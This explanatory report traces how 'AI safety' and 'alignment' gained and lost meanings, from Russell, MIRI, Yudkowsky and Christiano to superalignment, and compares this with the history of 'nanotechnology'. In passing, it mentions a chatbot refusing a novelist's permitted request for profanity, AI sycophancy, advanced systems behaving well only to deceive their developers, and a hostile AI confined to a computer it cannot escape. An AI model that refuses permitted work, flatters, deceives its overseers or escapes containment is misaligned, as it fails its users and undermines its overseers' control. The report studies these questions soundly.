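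The author thinks "AI safety" has "come full circle" and is once again shorthand for work on existential risk, although it also covers other concerns. The author recalls a researcher who said, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff". This is only one remark, but the researcher evidently associated "safety" with the more extreme worries.

Official documents use the phrase more broadly. After the 2023 summit, the British government commissioned the International AI Safety Report from a group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* cites the report as an example of treating safety as managing "the full spectrum of risks from advanced AI". That spectrum includes danger from the models themselves, as in the warning that Kyle took from the 2025 edition.

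The existential meaning is therefore now one of several, though specialists often assume it. People who use "AI safety" in this sense can no longer rely on the phrase to exclude the other meanings. If the essay's history is correct, they adopted it in 2015 partly because it was broad enough to include other concerns.

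## The dispute over "alignment"

Some people who disliked "AI safety" preferred "alignment", roughly the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the right goals. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wrote in *What does it mean for an AGI to be safe* that he told people he cared about "alignment" rather than "safety". But he added that the word was "slowly sliding backwards on the semantic treadmill" and that he might need a new one soon. He assumes that "alignment" once had a firmer meaning, which the people who first used it still dispute.

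### From "Friendly AI" to "AI alignment"

An older name for the subject was "Friendly AI", which a standard AI textbook co-written by the computer scientist Stuart Russell already discussed in 2009. The term "value alignment" is older than that edition. *User-agent value alignment* (Shapiro and Schachter, 2002) treated a user and a machine as a principal and an agent, the economists' terms for someone who delegates a task and someone who carries it out. The user and the machine have different values, and the machine can perceive and do only a few things. The paper offered a proof that it is always possible to create the conditions a user needs to trust such a machine. Few later papers cited it, so it may have had no influence on what followed.

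Russell wrote about a "value alignment problem" in November 2014, in an online debate about the dangers of AI. He was concerned that a machine's utility function, the measure of success it tries to maximize, might not match human values. An essay on Edge, the website that hosted the debate, makes a similar argument. In its example, a household robot learns something about when people want coffee by watching its owner make it in the morning, while a robot with an English owner learns about tea. The essay warns that badly aligned machines could end the human species, but it gives household robots and self-driving cars as a "much more immediate reason" to study the problem.

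On December 23, 2014, MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* announced a research plan that used similar vocabulary. Soares and Fallenstein's *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* called a smarter-than-human system "aligned with human interests", or simply "aligned", if it "reliably pursues beneficial goals". The short form made it easy to talk about alignment without saying what a system was aligned with.

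### Yudkowsky's field and Christiano's assistant

MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky gave "AI alignment" its broadest definition in *AI alignment* (Yudkowsky, 2015), published on the reference website Arbital. He used the phrase for the whole study of how to develop sufficiently advanced machines "such that running them produces good outcomes in the real world", and described "advanced" and "good" as placeholders for ideas still under debate. Under this definition, the field included design questions and also questions about the future, such as how quickly an AI's abilities might grow after passing certain thresholds. Russell's value alignment problem was the main part of the field but not all of it.

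Yudkowsky chose "alignment" to suggest pointing an AI in a direction, as engineers point a rocket. He thought "control problem" made it sound as if the rocket were already heading the wrong way and someone had to wrestle with it. He also disliked "AI safety", because engineers have no separate theory of "bridge safety" for building bridges that don't fall down.

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who had previously called his subject "AI control", wanted a name for something narrower. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, published on April 7, 2018, he called an AI system aligned with its operator if it is *trying* to do what the operator wants. He compared it to a human assistant who works as hard as possible for an employer but still makes mistakes. An assistant who buys apples, thinking the employer likes them, is aligned in Christiano's sense even if the employer prefers oranges, because the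 assistant is trying to do what the employer wants. Knowing more would make the assistant more useful, but not more aligned.

The two definitions classify some important cases differently. An AI that sincerely tried to help its operator but started a war through political clumsiness would be aligned under Christiano's definition, although running it would have been a disaster. An AI with hostile goals might do useful work inside a secure computer that it couldn't escape. Yudkowsky's definition of alignment includes designing that computer, because it helps to produce good outcomes, but Christiano explicitly excludes such methods.

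One of critics' two main objections to Christiano's definition was that it made some urgent problems look like matters of mere competence. An AI that meant well could still give people persuasive but mistaken moral arguments, or new powers faster than they could learn to use them. One defender of the definition thought a well-motivated AI would readily see that it should help people understand their own values, but a critic replied that being willing to help was the easy part.

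The other objection was that nobody can say exactly when a machine is "trying". The robot that watches its owner make coffee has to assume something about how people's behavior reflects their wishes. If its assumptions are bad enough, it will pursue something unrelated to what the owner wants, and it is hard to say whether it is trying to help and failing or has a different goal. Christiano conceded much of this in his essay, calling his definition "extremely imprecise". He hoped that a more exact concept would emerge as research progressed.

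### Was the word broad at first?

In February 2023, Christiano took part in an online argument about whether "AI alignment" and "AI existential safety" should mean the same thing. Another participant said that "alignment" had started out broad and that Christiano had, probably without meaning to, added a narrower sense. As evidence, the participant cited Yudkowsky's Arbital page and a 2017 document in which Christiano had defined AI alignment as building systems that reliably serve human interests. The participant wanted everyone to return to the broad meaning.

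Christiano agreed that some people had used the word broadly, but did not agree that its meaning had clearly been broad. He recalled that MIRI's Rob Bensinger had suggested "alignment" to him as a replacement for "AI control", in a discussion of how developers could delegate to the AI they built. He said that nearly every problem people discussed as alignment was about the goals an AI would have. He also thought Yudkowsky's broad definition was a bad one. Many people who work on AI ethics or on making AI more capable believe that their research will lead to better outcomes, so under that definition they could all say that they worked on alignment. Christiano added that anyone who defines the word so widely has no grounds to complain when others use it for almost anything.

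MIRI's own documents don't settle the dispute. Taylor et al. (2016) described two approaches to "aligning" advanced machine-learning systems: giving a system the right objective, and making it avoid serious side effects even if its objective was "imperfectly aligned". The paper therefore used "aligned" for a match between goals and "aligning" for something wider. Soares (2017), in *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, described the problem as aligning AI "with operators' goals", which is close to the definition Christiano published a year later.

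Yudkowsky wrote down a broad definition before Christiano published his narrow one. The Arbital page is dated March 26, 2015, and was last updated on January 27, 2017. The surviving wording may therefore be almost two years newer than the page, but it is still more than 14 months older than Christiano's essay. An older version that called the subject "value alignment theory" was just as broad. Christiano at first thought the page was much newer, because a major web archive had not saved it until late 2017, but he accepted the correction.

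This doesn't show what most people meant by the word. Yudkowsky was describing how he wanted to use it, and MIRI's December 2014 definition had been about a machine's goals. To find out how common each meaning was, someone would have to classify each use of the word in the talks, papers and forum posts of 2015 to 2017.

A third account, in which "alignment" originally referred to the danger of extinction, fits the dates less well. *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one* recalls that people who worried about existential risk began using "AI alignment" for the problem of stopping a superintelligent system from going rogue and killing everyone. They may well have meant that, but the 2002 report was about trust between users and machines, and Russell was also thinking of household robots. Christiano has said that "alignment" never just meant that an AI doesn't kill everyone. Someone who had argued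 the opposite conceded that the word had never referred exclusively to existential risk, but maintained that people on LessWrong, a forum where much of this discussion takes place, had usually used it that way.

Carroll (2018), in *Overview of current AI Alignment Approaches*, found no single accepted definition of "alignment" in the research literature, though Christiano's had gained "a decent amount of traction". In a December 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano narrowed the term to "intent alignment", which he defined as an AI trying to do what people want it to do.

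### Whose wishes count?

Christiano's definition still leaves open whose wishes the AI should follow. In January 2017, *The Value Alignment Problem's Problem*, a Duck of Minerva post, reported that AI researchers, when pressed, usually said a "value-aligned" system followed the user's values, although Russell had written about the values of the whole human race. The post also complained that by "values" these researchers meant preferences, or what someone happens to want.

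In Noema's *Human-Compatible AI*, Russell explains that he uses "value" in the technical sense, as a measure of how desirable anything is, "from pizza to paradise". He thinks "preferences" would cause less confusion. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues against building the whole subject on preferences, because people's values have content that a ranking of options leaves out, and the theory of rational choice doesn't determine which preferences are morally acceptable. It argues that an AI system should follow standards suited to its social role, not simply the preferences of its user, its developer or humanity as a whole.

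*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) had defined the "agent alignment problem" as how to create agents that "behave in accordance with the user's intentions". This sounds like Christiano's definition, but it is about what the agent does rather than what it is trying to do. The assistant who buys apples for someone who wants oranges would not be aligned under this definition.

The table applies each definition to a hypothetical chatbot that its developer trained not to swear. The chatbot reliably refuses to, even when a novelist asks it to write dialogue for a foul-mouthed sailor.

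| Definition | Is the chatbot aligned? | With whom? |
|---|---|---|
| Russell's value alignment, 2014 | Unclear, because people disagree about swearing in fiction. | The human race |
| Soares and Fallenstein, 2014 | The definition doesn't apply, because it covers only smarter-than-human systems. | Human interests |
| Yudkowsky, 2015–2017 | The refusal doesn't settle it. The training belongs to the field only if it helps advanced AI turn out well. | Nobody in particular, since outcomes are what count |
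| Christiano, 2018 | Yes, if it is trying to do what the developer wants. It is not aligned with the novelist. | Whoever counts as the operator |
| *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, 2018 | No for the novelist, but yes for a user who wants clean language. | The user |
| *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, 2024 | Probably yes if it is a children's tutor, and probably no if it is a writing assistant for adults. | The standards of its role |

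Christiano's answer depends on whether the chatbot is trying to do what its developer wants, and the refusals don't show that. Training may simply have made certain words very unlikely, in which case the chatbot isn't trying to do anything. A developer could look for better evidence in cases that the training didn't cover. If the chatbot also avoided insults in invented slang, but swore when the developer told it that swearing was allowed in a particular novel, it would be more natural to say that it was trying to follow the developer's wishes.

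Some people regard the chatbot as a fair test of alignment even though swearing hardly matters. They reason that developers who can't stop a chatbot from swearing when users provoke it probably couldn't stop a more powerful system from doing something terrible. On this view, the novelist's frustration is a sign that the developers are in control. But failing to stop the swearing is stronger evidence of a lack of control than success is of control over a more powerful system. Swearing is easy to recognize and a mistake does little harm, so developers can keep correcting the chatbot until it stops. They couldn't count on having that chance with a system capable of killing everyone.

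### Language models and product training

For several years, the question of whether such training counted as alignment was mostly theoretical. *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, which continues the essay on "AI safety", credits the language model GPT-3 with changing this. GPT-3 had learned only to predict the next piece of text and didn't follow instructions, but a clever user could get it to translate by starting a list. After "Strawberry -> Fraise" and "Orange -> Orange", it would probably continue "Apple ->" with "Pomme". The model could already translate, but developers had to train it to act as if it wanted to do what people asked.

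Reward modeling was one way to do this. People judge a system's behavior, a second model learns to predict their judgments, and further training pushes the system toward behavior that the second model rates highly. Researchers had proposed this technique for aligning future AI, and OpenAI used a version of it to train ChatGPT, which made the product easier to use.

According to the essay, AI researchers then began to use "alignment" for getting language models to do what people want. The essay argues that the word should refer only to getting them to *want* to do it, because a model may also fail because it doesn't know enough. Another critic complained that some of what OpenAI called alignment was not alignment, and considered getting GPT to understand and follow instructions better to be capability work.

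Christiano accepted only part of this. He agreed that teaching a model to understand instructions improves its capability. But he would call it alignment when a developer trains a model to follow instructions it already understands, even in an ordinary product. By this test, the chatbot's training counts, because the chatbot already understood what swearing was. He thought it was a poor reason to be angry with AI companies. He also thought the community that adopted "alignment" had defined it badly and built disputed claims about the future into its definitions, so he didn't believe that outsiders had corrupted a clear term. Another reply was that any word for catastrophic risk becomes diluted as it enters general use, so people who want the mainstream to discuss the risk should expect this.

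The most serious complaint in *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* is that the current uses of "alignment" all make the situation seem better than it is, a complaint that doesn't depend on what the word used to mean. A company that calls its model "aligned" may mean only that the model seems to behave well, but listeners may think the company has proof. The essay calls obtaining that proof the "assurance problem" and suggests that it may be much harder than alignment itself, because developers shape a model by trial and error and can't easily see what goals it has. "Aligned" also sounds like a yes-or-no property, although every current system sometimes misbehaves and nobody knows how much misbehavior would be acceptable in a more powerful one.

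Aligned systems could also do great harm if the people or organizations they obey have bad aims. The essay's example is AI systems that serve companies whose real goal is profit, and it also mentions the possibility of a coup. These are good reasons to ask what someone means by "aligned". However, the essay doesn't quote any company making the misleading claim, so it gives little idea of how common the claim is.

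### The replacement names

People who wanted clearer language proposed several new terms. "AI existential safety", which the ARCHES research agenda used in 2020, names the aim without specifying a method. Its supporters want to keep it separate from "alignment" because governments could reduce the danger through regulation, without advancing alignment. They also point out that a modest improvement in alignment might make AI more dangerous if its main effect was to increase demand for AI products. Specialists still use the term, but it is long, and people easily shorten it to "AI safety", which brings back the ambiguity the longer term was meant to remove.

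"Superalignment" means aligning systems much more intelligent than people. Current methods may fail on such systems because they might behave well only to deceive their developers, or might work quite differently from current ones if earlier AI systems had designed them. OpenAI gave the name to a research team in July 2023 but dissolved it in May 2024, after both its leaders left. People still use the word for the problem, as the essay does.

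"AI notkilleveryoneism" is deliberately silly and very hard to misunderstand. Christiano was sympathetic to it as a name for the part of existential safety that aims to reduce the risk of an AI deliberately killing everyone. One participant in the February 2023 discussion suggested renaming the AI Alignment Forum, the website where it took place, along those lines, but the site kept its name. The term has remained informal, and it would be awkward in a grant application or a government report.

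*AI Alignment is a dangerously overloaded term* proposed replacing "alignment" with two words. "Aimability" means getting an AI to do what its developer, owner or user intends, whether or not that is good. "Goalcraft" means choosing goals that would lead to the best outcomes. The chatbot that doesn't swear is a success in aimability, and whether it should swear for a novelist is a question of goalcraft. This clear distinction would have prevented much of the argument about the chatbot, but neither word seems to have come into general use.

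### "Alignment" in 2026

The old definitions are still in circulation. LessWrong now hosts the page *AI alignment* (Yudkowsky et al.), whose February 2025 version kept the sentence about "good outcomes in the real world".

Students now meet several meanings of "alignment" at once. *Value Alignment* (Hu, 2026), a lecture for a Stanford course that winter, defined value alignment as designing AI agents that will do "what we really want them to do". Hu explained that this could mean what people intend, what they prefer, or what would be in their best interest. One of the lecture's examples was sycophancy, an AI's tendency to flatter its users. A user may prefer flattery when honest criticism would serve them better, so the same reply can be aligned in one sense and misaligned in another. Hu noted that these readings all leave out "people other than the user", and added a fourth, in which an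 aligned agent does what is morally right. None of the four definitions mentions extinction, though an AI that did what was morally right would presumably not cause it.

Writers on AI risk were also still citing Christiano's definition in 2026. "A Real-Life Example of an Aligned System Killing Hundreds of People", a post from July of that year, links to *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*. Its title makes sense only if an aligned system can be deadly.

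## Where the comparison between the two cases holds and where it fails

Drexler has taken part in both debates. He discussed AI safety around 1990 with Marvin Minsky, the AI pioneer who chaired his doctoral committee. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a talk in London, Drexler (2018) said that for years people could talk about nanotechnology but not about advanced AI, and that "now it's the other way around". By then, people who worried about AI were already studying what had happened to his proposal.

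### What other writers have compared

The most careful study is Open Philanthropy's *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017), by Luke Muehlhauser, who chose his cases partly because they resembled research on AI risk as it stood in mid-2016. He grouped molecular nanotechnology with cryonics, as two fields that had hardly grown. He thought the early advocates of both had written for the public before doing much technical work, and had been dismissive of scientists in neighboring fields, who were chemists in Drexler's case. Those scientists resented the attention the newcomers got, which some wrongly suspected had brought in a lot of money, and worked to keep them out. Muehlhauser was very unsure that any of this had mattered, because doubts about feasibility alone might explain the slow growth.

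The later history of AI risk partly tests his idea. The people who warned about that risk also reached the public early, through online essays and a well-known book, and their field grew anyway. *The failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers*, a critical essay by an outsider, lists Geoffrey Hinton, who helped to develop the methods behind modern AI, among the scientists who endorsed their fears. By contrast, Drexler's best-known admirer among chemists, Smalley, became his best-known critic. Writing for the public first may do little damage if leading scientists in the neighboring field are later persuaded.

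Some people in the AI safety community have warned in online discussions against seeking grants from the National Science Foundation, because they believe government money derailed nanotechnology by changing what researchers had to do to succeed. J. Storrs Hall similarly argues in *Where Is My Flying Car?* that established scientists won the competition for federal funds partly by discrediting their rivals. Critics reply that Hall attributes a worldwide decline to conditions in one country. *Drexler's Nanotech Forecast* agrees with much of his account but raises the question of why the military didn't fund the research either.

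The funding record also counts against Hall, since molecular manufacturing had no established program to derail before 2000. The warning makes more sense as the weaker claim that new money can draw researchers toward questions that win grants, even if it takes nothing away from existing work. But in that case the AI safety community should worry about company money as much as it does about government money.

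Other comparisons are about the technologies, not their names. The Conversation's *Navigating the risks and benefits of AI*, by scholars of innovation, warns that AI developers have not learned from nanotechnology to listen to a wide enough range of experts and members of the public. It also mentions gray goo as an existential risk of nanotechnology, which shows how easily the word's two meanings are still confused. Skeptics about AI risk sometimes point out that Drexler's forecasts failed. In 1986 he expected assemblers within about 30 years, and nobody has built one. That is a reason to check anyone's forecasts carefully, but it doesn't show who changed the meaning of a word.

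None of these writers compares the two disputes over names point by point. The comparison below is this report's own, although it uses some of their evidence.

| Feature | "Nanotechnology" | "AI safety" and "alignment" |
|---|---|---|
| Who made the word known | Mainly Drexler | Yudkowsky, Russell, Christiano, Amodei and others |
| Early meaning | Fairly settled among general readers, though engineers had others | Disputed among the people who first used the words |
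| Money and definitions | One large federal program with an official definition | Companies, philanthropists and several governments, with no common definition |
| What happened to the narrower meaning | Leading figures tried to exclude it | Other meanings outnumber it |
| What happened to the people who held it | The NNI largely left them out | Many work for AI companies or government institutes |
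| The technology itself | Not built | In use, though not in the form that people fear most |

### Founders, meanings and money

*Nanotechnology was the AI of the 2000s. What can we learn?* credits Drexler with having "resurrected and massively expanded" a talk by Feynman that few people had discussed before the 1980s. Drexler was so closely tied to the word that he was clearly the one who lost when its meaning changed, and opponents could easily damage his idea by damaging his reputation. People who fear AI have no single founder, so their claim to have lost a word is harder to state, but an opponent can't discredit all of them at once.

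Both groups have been accused of losing words that were never firmly theirs. *Drexler's Nanotech Forecast* calls Drexler's meaning the standard one for about a decade, until "more mainstream authorities co-opted the term". The general public did roughly use the word his way, but British measurement scientists did not. *The failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers* describes nearly the same thing happening twice in AI, first when groups with smaller worries took over "AI safety", and again when outsiders took over "AI alignment", the term that the people who feared extinction had moved to.

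Drexler turned to "atomically precise manufacturing" after "nanotechnology" had changed its meaning, but MIRI was already calling systems "aligned" in December 2014, at about the time its allies were adopting "AI safety". Those allies also seem to have chosen "safety" partly because it was broad, which gives them little ground to object when others use it broadly. The charge that outsiders captured the term is therefore weaker for "AI safety" than for "nanotechnology". It is a little stronger for "alignment", because most of its early users had very powerful machines in mind, even when they disagreed about the definition.

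The AI boom is also much larger than the nanotechnology boom was. Gizmodo's *Remember When Nanotech Was the Next Big Thing* counts about 1,200 nanotechnology start-ups and tens of thousands in AI, with venture funding in the billions for nanotechnology and the hundreds of billions for AI. Yet "nanotechnology" had the more powerful definition, because 25 agencies reported their spending under it. No government or company has had that kind of authority over "alignment". The British and American institutes dropped "safety" from their names instead of imposing a meaning on it.

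A conference can still spread a broad meaning without any such authority. Language Log quotes the description of a conference track on AI alignment, which covers topics "including but not limited to" how to model people's varied preferences, how to supervise increasingly capable systems, and how to protect systems from malicious users. Each conference that publishes such a list makes the broad meaning more familiar. This is much closer to drift than to redefinition. It also leaves objectors with nobody to lobby, whereas Drexler's supporters had a bill in Congress to argue over.

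The same list shows why "outnumbered" describes the AI case better than "excluded". People who fear extinction worry about how to supervise systems more capable than their makers, and they could submit a paper on that problem. The closest parallel to Drexler's exclusion is the American center's 2025 instruction to concentrate on "demonstrable risks". If officials used that phrase to reject all work on loss of control, the two cases would be much more alike.

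### Working inside the companies

The two cases differ most in what happened to the people involved. Drexler's allies were absent from the NNI's workshop in December 2003, whereas their counterparts in AI found jobs at the organizations they were worried about. David Krueger, an AI researcher, says in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that many researchers think they have to work in industry to study the most advanced models. This is only partly right, because some company employees have little more access to those models than academics do.

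Richard Ngo, who joined DeepMind in 2018 and OpenAI in 2021, argues that these insiders did much of the damage to the word. In *What just happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization*, he traces how researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic came to use "alignment research" for work that made AI more capable. One example is WebGPT, a system that let OpenAI's language models browse the web and became the direct predecessor of ChatGPT. Ngo remembers a colleague presenting it as an alignment project, on the grounds that a model that could look things up would be more honest.

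Ngo's example from Anthropic is its first paper, which proposed to "tackle alignment directly" by training a general-purpose assistant to be helpful, honest and harmless. He objects that the company was inventing an assistant so that it would have something to align, rather than correcting one that already existed.

Christiano, who worked on training models with human feedback at OpenAI, thinks the technique mattered less to ChatGPT's success than critics suppose. He expects that training on examples of good conversation would have had a very similar effect. Ngo replies by citing OpenAI's own results, in which people preferred the output of a small model trained with human feedback to that of a model more than a hundred times larger trained without it. This is good evidence that the technique was commercially valuable, but it doesn't show that the researchers were insincere, because a method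 can help a company sell a product and also help people control it.

Readers of an earlier post in Ngo's series, *What just happened? A retrospective of AI alignment*, raised harder objections. One suggested that alignment researchers advanced AI's capabilities more than its alignment because capabilities were much easier to advance. Another thought that companies with worried employees had done more good alignment work than their replacements would have. Both objections concern whether the researchers helped the world, which doesn't settle whether Ngo is right about the word.

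If he is right, some of the earlier users of "alignment" stretched the word themselves, and gained salaries, influence and access to advanced models by doing so. "Capture" is then the wrong term for much of what happened, because capture requires new users to gain at the expense of earlier ones. Drexler and his allies had no comparable opportunity, because no company was selling an early version of a molecular factory that they could take jobs improving.

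Sunscreen particles will not develop into a desktop factory, so a chemist who improves them has no particular reason to read *Nanosystems*. A chatbot, however, may well be a precursor of the systems people fear, and experiments on it can provide evidence about them. This difference in the technology makes the two meanings of "alignment" harder to separate and gives people a better reason not to. But it also gives a company a plausible reason to describe ordinary product work as preparation for something much more important.

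### Testing Grodal's cycle on AI

In Grodal's cycle, a field's core communities widen its boundaries to gain resources, then try to narrow them once newcomers arrive. She studied only nanotechnology, so applying the cycle to AI extends her work. If AI follows the same cycle, then once money arrives, people with little attachment to the field should claim to belong to it and stretch its name to fit what they already do. The core communities should respond by narrowing the definition and using it to challenge those claims.

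The record supports the last prediction best. Some of the core adopted the narrower term "AI existential safety", and members of the community complain of "safety washing", the use of safety language for publicity. A reader of *How the AI safety community can counter safety washing* agreed that the practice is "all over the place". The timing fits less well, because the ARCHES agenda used the narrower term in 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT set off the largest wave of investment. Peterson complained about "wannabes" almost two years before the NNI, so in both cases some of the core seem to have reacted to early signs of growth rather than to the large sums that came later.

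There is less evidence that newcomers have rushed to claim the "AI safety" label. Woolley checked how many of the companies in nanotechnology directories had the technology, but nobody seems to have done a similar check for AI safety. Broad conference tracks and complaints about safety washing fit the prediction, but they don't show how many people joined the field because of the label.

It is also unclear which money should count. A commenter on *The failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers* guessed that all the funding for technical and policy work on AI risk over 20 years was less than one year's budget at CERN, the European physics laboratory, which he put at about €1.2 billion. Investors have given AI companies hundreds of billions of dollars. A chemist in 2001 could get a grant by calling her work nanotechnology, but a company doesn't need to say "alignment" to raise money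 for a new model. The word may help it recruit staff or reassure regulators, but from Grodal's cycle we would expect a weaker rush to adopt the word for those benefits than for grants.

Ngo's history is the most serious problem for the cycle. According to Grodal, core communities try to keep the field's name and its membership consistent with each other, while communities with weak ties to the field follow their own interests. Ngo instead describes people with very strong ties stretching the name for years as the money grew, and he thinks this continues. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* quotes his warning about "alignment research" that closely resembles work to make AI more capable, especially the effort to build automated alignment researchers. He also says that "AI safety" is now mainly useful for describing a social cluster, which would mean that the field still has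 members but they no longer share a meaning for its name.

The cycle can be tested only if membership of the core doesn't depend on how someone uses the word. Otherwise a defender could explain away any counterexample, for instance by saying that researchers moved to the periphery when they joined companies. A fair test would start with a list of core members, such as everyone who had published on AI risk before 2018, and then compare how they and later arrivals used "alignment" in each year. The results would count against the cycle if the people on the list did most to broaden the word, or if the broad uses became common well before the money arrived.

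### Four ways to respond

A group whose word has changed meaning can defend the original meaning, add a qualifier, choose another name, or describe its goal in a full sentence instead of using a name. People have tried all four in both cases.

Defending a word can offend the people whose help the group needs. Richard Jones once criticized his fellow nanoscientists for promising too much. An essay on the Foresight Institute's website agreed with him, but compared nanoscientists who called their work nanotechnology to the proverbial man who murders his parents (and, in the usual joke, then asks the court to pity an orphan). The comparison was aimed at Jones, one of the few academic physicists who took Drexler's work seriously enough to argue with it in detail. In AI, the people defending a word also have to agree on what it means. In 2023, when one of them asked everyone to return to the broad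 meaning of "alignment", Christiano replied that the broad definition had been a bad one.

Adding a qualifier is easier, but it leaves the unqualified word to others. People who said "molecular nanotechnology" were accepting, in practice, that "nanotechnology" alone could mean something else. People who say "superalignment" accept the same about "alignment". An online commenter called hollerith uses "superalignment" for the danger of extinction because he thinks it futile to stop other people from using "alignment" in their own ways. The qualifier may also depend on an organization that can lose interest, as OpenAI did when it dissolved its superalignment team after less than a year.

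Choosing a new name means giving up any respect the old one has earned or is about to earn. John Walker recalls on Fourmilab that he wrote "molecular engineering" in a 1990 paper because "nanotechnology" had begun to acquire "an odour of flakiness". He later noted that "nanotechnology" had become entirely respectable. Drexler's replacement, APM, was a clearer term, but little of a field formed around it. According to *The failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers*, the people who feared AI replaced their names so often that the only one most people now understand is "AI Doomers", which their opponents invented and many of those it describes dislike.

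A new name can succeed when institutions come with it. Open Philanthropy's history of bioethics describes how philosophers, theologians and others took over much of medical ethics from American doctors, who had neglected it. In 1972, none of the 94 medical schools that answered a survey required a course in the subject. By 1984, 84 percent of schools did, and the newcomers had written the textbooks. Muehlhauser estimates that funders spent $10–20 million on the field from the late 1960s through the 1970s. The bioethicists had an advantage over Drexler because hospitals and courts already needed answers to bioethical questions.

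Describing the goal in full avoids most arguments about who gets to define a word. The National Research Council's committee did this in 2006 when it asked whether people could build complex products with molecular precision. It examined Drexler's proposal more closely than the law's phrase "molecular self-assembly" required. Britain's AI institute listed the loss of human control among its concerns in 2023, and it kept working on that problem after the government removed "safety" from the institute's name.

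A descriptive sentence can't serve as a job title, a search term or a department name, and it lacks the excitement that made people want to borrow the word "nanotechnology". Officials can also drop a description as easily as a name. The American announcement of 2025, for example, left out loss of control.
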